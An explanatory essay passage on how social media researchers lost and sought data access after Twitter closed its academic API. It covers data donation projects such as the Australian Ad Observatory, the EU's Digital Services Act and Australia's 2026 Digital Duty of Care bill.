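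The academic API lasted little more than two years. Twitter announced in February 2023 that it would end free access. *Web Scraping for Research* (2024) puts the price of comparable access at roughly US$500,000 a year. A former employee told Reuters reporter Sheila Dang that the company urgently needed to raise revenue and cut costs. This time the motive was commercial, and no privacy scandal was involved. Bruns had wrongly doubted that a platform would build such an API voluntarily, but he was right that researchers could not rely on a platform's goodwill.

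### Four paths for researchers

In *After the 'APIcalypse'*, Bruns set out four ways researchers could respond to the loss of access. They could walk away, lobby for change, accommodate the platforms or break the rules. He expected researchers to try all four, often at the same time.

Walking away meant leaving the field or moving to platforms with more open data, such as Reddit and Wikipedia. Bruns objected that this would leave the largest platforms unexamined. Moving to more open platforms also proved unreliable, because in 2023 Reddit ended public access to Pushshift, the archive from which many researchers got Reddit data. Rieder gave up on Netvizz but stayed in the field, and co-wrote *Social Media Data Access in the Post-API Age* (2026) with Borra, Peeters and colleagues, a guide to the routes still open to researchers.

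The best evidence on who left Twitter comes from a survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group that campaigns for access. Josephine Lukito of the University of Texas at Austin helped run it. In September 2023 the coalition emailed its own members and several academic mailing lists, and Dang reported the answers of 167 researchers. They listed 30 cancelled projects, 47 that had stalled, 27 that had moved to other platforms and 47 that were continuing.

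Megan Brown presented what is almost certainly the same survey at a conference in 2024. According to Bruns's notes in *The Closure of the Twitter Academic API* (2024), 168 research groups had responded, and about 60 per cent of projects had stalled, ended or moved. In the Reuters figures, 104 projects were affected, which is 62 per cent of 167 responses, or 69 per cent of the 151 projects whose fate is listed. These percentages don't describe Twitter research as a whole, because the coalition had campaigned against the closure and people who had lost a project had more reason to reply.

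Bruns's notes also say that over half the researchers cancelled projects for fear of being sued. That can't be right if there were only 30 cancellations. In Dang's more plausible version, 104 of the 167 respondents named legal action as a concern. Two months before the survey, X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that published critical reports about the platform.

Among researchers who planned to move, Reddit was by far the most popular choice, followed by TikTok and YouTube, according to CJR's *Q&A* (2023), the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s interview with Lukito. Some tools could not move, including Botometer, an Indiana University program that detected automated Twitter accounts and stopped being useful without the API. Musk had cited Botometer when he complained about the number of bots on Twitter.

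The second path was to lobby. Bruns had little hope of persuading the companies directly, and Twitter's actions in 2023 supported his view. More than 83 organisations and 450 individuals asked it to keep its API free, according to the Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, but Twitter did not. Bruns saw more promise in legislators, though he expected little from the US Congress and thought the European Parliament was willing to act but had little leverage. He underestimated the Europeans, who have since passed a law requiring large platforms to give researchers access. It is unclear whether the platforms comply, and one conference talk that Bruns summarised in *Social Media Access Days 2026* (2026) accused large online marketplaces of deliberately frustrating researchers' requests for data.

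Researchers who took the third path, accommodation, worked with whatever the platforms still offered. Bruns warned that they would have to piece together incomplete data from several sources, on topics someone else had chosen. They also risked being unable to check what they were given. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that researchers had no other data to check against what Facebook supplied through Social Science One. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given them left out about half of its US users. The missing users had no clear political leaning, so anyone using the data to study polarisation was looking at an unusually political group. A researcher discovered the error after noticing that the data didn't match a report Facebook had published.

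Facebook's other offerings were limited too. CrowdTangle, a tool that tracked popular public posts, restored some of what researchers had lost, but it didn't include comments, and Meta closed it in 2024. According to the summary of Freelon and colleagues' paper, CrowdTangle's replacement covers only accounts and groups with audiences above a threshold of 15,000 to 25,000, and researchers have to analyse the data inside Meta's system. If Mia, Tom and Priya had discussed the flooded bridge on Facebook, the replacement probably wouldn't include their posts.

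The last path was to break the rules, chiefly by scraping against a platform's terms of service. In its defence, Bruns argued that a court might decide the benefit to society outweighs the harm of breaking a contract, and that the freedom to do research is a recognised human right. But he was uneasy about it, because scraping a site like Facebook could require a fake account, which might deceive real users. He also doubted that researchers could win a long contest with companies that control their own websites.

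American courts have since given scraping some support. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, a 2024 case against a company that sells scraped data, the judge objected that X would "hold for sale information open to all" (quoted in Digital Rights Foundation's *Limits on data scraping*). Freelon and colleagues cite this and two other cases to defend unofficial data collection. But these rulings don't bind Australian courts, and a researcher with the law on their side may still be unable to afford a lawsuit. A judge dismissed X's case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate in March 2024, eight months after it began, and X appealed.

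The ethical question remains even where scraping is lawful. Scrapers don't usually ask users for consent, and neither did TrISMA, which had Twitter's permission to use its API. But a platform can impose conditions on API users, such as deleting a tweet when its author does, whereas someone who scrapes has to adopt such safeguards voluntarily. An ethics committee can require them of a university researcher, but it has no authority over a commercial data broker.

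Bruns returned to the four paths in a keynote in Frankfurt in March 2026. In the abstract of *Nearly a Decade after the APIcalypse* (2026), he still calls Cambridge Analytica a "convenient excuse" and reports that researchers have now tried all four paths on different platforms. He adds that the disruption made many of them think critically about how and why they had used API data. Rebekah Tromble, another researcher in the field, had pressed for such reflection in 2019, when she opened a keynote by suggesting that digital media researchers needed to get over themselves. Bruns recorded her remarks on his blog in *Some Provocations to Social Media Researchers after the Cambridge Analytica Moment* (2019).

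## Data donation and the case for access required by law

Even a complete archive of public posts doesn't record who saw them. Suppose the Australian Twittersphere collection had captured one user's warning about a flooded bridge and another user's correction. A researcher could count the replies and retweets, but couldn't tell whether Twitter had shown the warning to 10,000 people and the correction to only 50.

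In the 2024 article *Social Media Algorithms are Shrouded in Secrecy. We're Trying to Change That*, Daniel Angus of the DMRC points out that each user sees different content, which soon disappears from the feed. Researchers therefore can't learn what other people saw by looking at their own feeds or searching for the posts later.

An algorithm audit systematically tests, from outside the platform, what a ranking, recommendation or advertising system shows to whom. Researchers who can't get the platform's own records can set up test accounts and note what appears, or ask volunteers to share what they see, which is called data donation. DMRC researchers have helped build several national projects based on data donation.

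### The Australian Ad Observatory

Advertising is especially hard to study from outside, because an advertiser can choose a narrow audience and nobody else sees the ad. The *Australian Ad Observatory Participant Information Sheet* (2021), from the Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), calls these "dark ads" and warns that they could discriminate or spread false information unnoticed. The centre brings together researchers from several Australian universities. According to QUT's *How does Facebook control the ads you see?*, Mark Andrejevic of Monash University and Angus led the centre's project to collect such ads from ordinary Facebook users.

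A volunteer installs an extension in the web browser on a laptop or desktop computer and provides general demographic information. When the volunteer opens Facebook, the extension looks for posts marked as sponsored and sends copies to the researchers. According to Education Career's *Facebook users map ads*, the extension collects only the ads. The researchers can compare the ads that different groups of volunteers saw.

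Angus reported that by 2024 the project had nearly 800,000 donated ads from more than 2,100 people, or about 380 each. Nickels (2024), in *ADM+S researchers to reveal findings*, counts 357,849 unique ads from July 2021 to December 2023. The larger figure probably includes repeat appearances of the same ad. The ADM+S project page lists only 328,107 unique ads and 1,909 participants for the first phase, which finished in March 2024. The centre doesn't explain the difference, though it may have removed duplicates and volunteers who sent nothing. A second phase runs until 2027.

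An average of 380 ads is low, because it amounts to less than one every two days for someone who took part for the full two and a half years. Most volunteers probably left early, or mainly used Facebook on their phones, where a desktop extension records nothing.

The collection is still good evidence that certain ads ran, because one volunteer seeing an illegal ad is enough to show that Facebook displayed it in Australia. The researchers found more than 100 scam ads with doctored pictures of celebrities, as well as ads for illegal offshore gambling. They worked with the broadcaster ABC, the consumer group CHOICE and health organisations including VicHealth, which could use such findings.

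The ads are much weaker evidence of how common a problem is. Northcott, Sievert and colleagues (2025) found 1,703 ads for top-selling unhealthy food brands, which 141 advertisers had placed in 367 people's feeds. Those people were more than a sixth of the volunteers, but the share among all Australian Facebook users could be quite different. People who join a study of targeted advertising may worry more about privacy than most, and may have changed their settings in ways that affect the ads they get.

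Donated ads also can't show why someone saw them. Nickels reports that women saw a disproportionate number of ads for "buy now, pay later" services, while men saw a disproportionate number for credit cards. Advertisers may have chosen those audiences, or Facebook's software may have learned who was more likely to click. The women who volunteered may also have differed from the men in age or income. To separate these explanations, researchers would need the advertisers' settings and a record of who could have received each ad but didn't.

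Donation solves the consent problem that TrISMA could not, because the researchers ask volunteers first and the extension leaves out posts by the volunteers' friends, who have not consented. The plan was to release the ads as a public dataset, and ADM+S told volunteers that the risk of harm was negligible because it would collect no identifying information. This is reasonable for a single ad, but hundreds of ads linked to one person's age, gender and location could reveal much more. The risk therefore depends on which of these data stay linked in the public dataset.

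The Australian Search Experience, another ADM+S project, came closer to a controlled test. Its browser extension ran the same searches on each volunteer's computer, so researchers could compare people's results without their choice of searches affecting the comparison. The volunteers were again self-selected.

The Australian Internet Observatory, which Angus and his colleagues announced in 2024 with support from the ARDC, extends data donation to platforms such as TikTok and YouTube. It still depends on the platforms tolerating it, since a company can disable a browser extension, as Facebook did to ProPublica's.

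### What DMRC researchers asked for

DMRC researchers have therefore asked for a legal right to data as well. In 2023 the Australian government published a draft bill on misinformation, which would have let the media regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), demand information from platforms. Bruns, Matamoros-Fernandez and colleagues (2023) supported this in *DMRC Submission in response to the exposure draft* and wanted the powers to go further. Their Recommendation 6 would have required platforms to share data with "academics, civil society and/or governments". The list in the submission's opening summary includes journalists but not governments, and it requires researchers to be accredited without specifying by whom.

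They wanted researchers to have no access to private messages and to follow the national ethics guidelines. They argued that voluntary schemes were not enough because platforms could change them without notice and had supplied datasets with serious errors. The loss of Twitter's academic API had already hampered the centre's work on coordinated disinformation.

This request was mainly for public data, which could have made a new Australian Twittersphere collection possible. The submission asked for "wholistic" sharing but did not specify whether that also covered records of what people saw.

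The centre's next major submission, number 165 to a 2024 parliamentary inquiry into social media, recommended access for independent public-interest research similar to that under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), according to InDaily Queensland's *Social media inquiry deeply flawed* (2024). The submission also called for more openness about targeted advertising. Angus also argued for a European-style law in his article that year. He argued that governments that regulate platforms without knowing what happens on them risk making rules that are too broad or too narrow.

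By 2026 the requests had become more specific. In *Australia wants a ‘digital duty of care’*, Weatherall, Angus and Carah (2026) wanted the law to protect public-interest researchers from retaliation by platforms and to let them export data and publish their findings without restriction. They also wanted users to have stronger rights to download and donate their own data. These proposals address the weaknesses of earlier schemes. The export requirement, for example, would rule out an arrangement like Meta's replacement for CrowdTangle.

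Angus also contributed to a policy brief that proposes a national observatory to monitor platforms' algorithms, according to APO's *Daniel Angus*, an online policy library's list of his work.

### Data for researchers and data for the state

Two other DMRC researchers, Nicolas Suzor and Lucinda Nelson, took a more cautious position on the 2023 bill. They wrote *Submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (O'Shea, Suzor and Nelson, 2023) with Lizzie O'Shea of Digital Rights Watch, a charity that campaigns for privacy and free speech online. The three wanted ACMA to use its information powers only when it had an identifiable legal case against a platform or person, to collect only de-identified data, and to be barred from passing personal information to the police. They also suggested delaying the powers until the government had finished reviewing its privacy law.

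The two submissions agree on more than this suggests. O'Shea and colleagues wanted ACMA to report publicly on the records it made platforms keep, for example by publishing comparable figures on what kinds of content go viral. They worried mainly about a government agency with broad powers and little oversight, rather than a university studying public posts.

But they conflict on two points. Bruns and colleagues wanted to expand the powers that O'Shea and colleagues wanted to restrict, and Recommendation 6 named governments among those who could receive data. De-identification would also make some of the DMRC's research harder. Finding a group of accounts that post the same link within seconds of each other requires only a consistent code for each account, but working out who is behind them may require the names.

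A law could satisfy most of both submissions if platforms gave data directly to researchers and the regulator never held them. The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE) instead wanted researchers to get the data that ACMA had collected, which would mean that better research required the state to hold more information about what people say online.

The misinformation bill led to neither arrangement. The government brought a revised version to Parliament in 2024, and Digital Rights Watch (2024) repeated its objections to ACMA's powers. The government dropped the bill that November because it lacked the votes in the Senate.

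### How Europe's law works

The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union. Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data from these companies.

Researchers apply to the platform for access to public data, such as posts that anyone can see. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them, keep the data secure and request only what the project needs. Both academics and staff of non-profit groups can qualify.

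The conditions are stricter for data that are not public, such as records of what a recommendation system showed to different groups. Applicants must belong to a research organisation and make their results available free of charge. They apply to a national regulator, and the regulator in the country where the platform has its European base, often Ireland, makes the decision. If it approves the project, it orders the platform to provide the data.

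The platform then has 15 days to object. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that access would create a serious risk to security or to confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides. Under Social Science One, no independent body had the final say. The procedure is a sensible answer to the trade secrets argument. A company may have good reason to hide the exact weights in its ranking formula, which competitors could copy and spammers could exploit, but a researcher can often learn what matters from the results, such as how many people saw a false claim and how many saw the correction.

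Both routes cover only research into "systemic risks" in the European Union, including threats to elections, public health and fundamental rights. An Australian team could study those risks, but Article 40 would not help it rebuild a collection of Australian posts for research on Australia.

Researchers could not apply for non-public data under the DSA until late October 2025, so most of the evidence concerns public data, and it is discouraging. For *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), Mimizuka and colleagues surveyed researchers and interviewed 19 of them about access under the DSA. The researchers described complicated applications, difficulty getting credentials, and APIs that were hard to use even with credentials. Mimizuka and colleagues conclude that these obstacles widened existing gaps between richer and poorer institutions and between regions. Nineteen interviews can't establish how often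 applications fail, but the problems closely resemble those that led to the "missing middle" a decade earlier.

The European Commission can punish platforms that break the law. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. One obstacle was that X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from scraping. But the Commission had opened its case two years earlier, and a researcher with a three-year grant can't wait that long for data.

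### Where Australian law stands

Australia has taken up the idea through online safety law. The Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* explains that an independent review of the Online Safety Act recommended a legal duty for online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The government published draft legislation on 8 September 2026, and Parliament passed it on 25 November after a deal with the Greens, according to So's *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (2026).

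The September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), has a part on research and data access. The contents of the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) show that those provisions were still in the bill when the committee examined it in November. The House of Representatives had amended other parts or details by then, so the Act's final wording may differ from the draft described here.

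The draft would let the government make rules for one or more "data access schemes", which would determine which platforms must provide which data, and when. If the government never made these rules, the draft would not require platforms to give researchers any data. Australian researchers would therefore be in a weaker position than European researchers, whose right to public data is in the law itself.

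Only people employed by an Australian university could become approved researchers. This leaves out the journalists and civil society groups mentioned in the DMRC's 2023 submission, and probably PhD students with a scholarship but no university job. The rules could let the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, grant and revoke approval. The Commissioner also enforces the online safety laws, so researchers testing whether those laws work would need approval from the agency they were studying. Clear criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this problem, but the draft leaves the criteria to the rules.

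Each project would also need ethics approval, relate to a matter in the Online Safety Act, and count as being in the public interest under the rules. These conditions could exclude much political research. UTS (2026), an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney, concludes that the draft's duty of care is unlikely to cover risks to democracy or elections, which are central to the DSA. A study of gambling ads aimed at teenagers would probably qualify, but Bruns's test for echo chambers might not, and neither might the research on misleading election advertising that Angus and his colleagues did during the 2025 federal campaign.

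The draft is better on cost because platforms could charge no more than the reasonable expense of providing the data, which would prevent the kind of pricing that ended much Twitter research in 2023. A platform that broke the rules could face a penalty of 6,000 penalty units, or about A$2 million at the 2024 value of A$330 a unit. Courts can fine companies up to five times as much, or almost A$10 million, but that is little for a firm like Meta. The bill would raise penalties to as much as 5 per cent of global revenue, according to So, who doesn't say whether this applies to refusing researchers data.

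The draft again leaves the details of privacy to the rules. *Information for research about online safety matters*, the equivalent provision in British law, states that regulations can't require any use of personal data that would breach data protection law. Angus thinks platforms' privacy objections are "possibly valid" but often cynical. These objections deserve more weight for data on what people viewed than for public posts, because someone who reads about addiction or divorce and never comments has published nothing. Researchers can answer many questions without individual viewing records. To study the flood, they would only need to know how many people in Riverton saw Mia's warning and how many also saw Priya's correction. But totals can hide who missed out, a complaint Weatherall and colleagues make about platforms' own transparency reports, so some audits will need detailed data in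 a secure system.

The draft's boldest provision would let an approved researcher use a false identity, which the draft calls a "sock puppet", to open a test account, record what appears and test how the service responds, whatever the platform's terms of service say. People who did so in good faith would be immune from civil lawsuits. They could interact with real users only as far as necessary to keep the account open. The provision answers much of Bruns's worry about fake accounts, as well as the fear of legal action that many researchers reported in 2023.

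Researchers could also use such accounts to study another part of the new law. *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) reports that users will be able to opt out of algorithmic feeds. A researcher could open two accounts with the same age, location and followed accounts, turn off the algorithm in one, and record both feeds for a month. Any consistent difference would be good evidence of what the algorithm adds. Researchers would still need donated data or the platform's records to find out how many real people saw the same thing.

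The immunity has limits too. An Australian statute can't stop a company from suing in an American court, and the draft's research provisions don't prevent a platform from detecting and closing a test account. The provisions also don't protect data donation, because a volunteer who installs a browser extension is using a real identity. Weatherall and colleagues wanted users to have a right to download and donate their own data, but the provisions don't include one.
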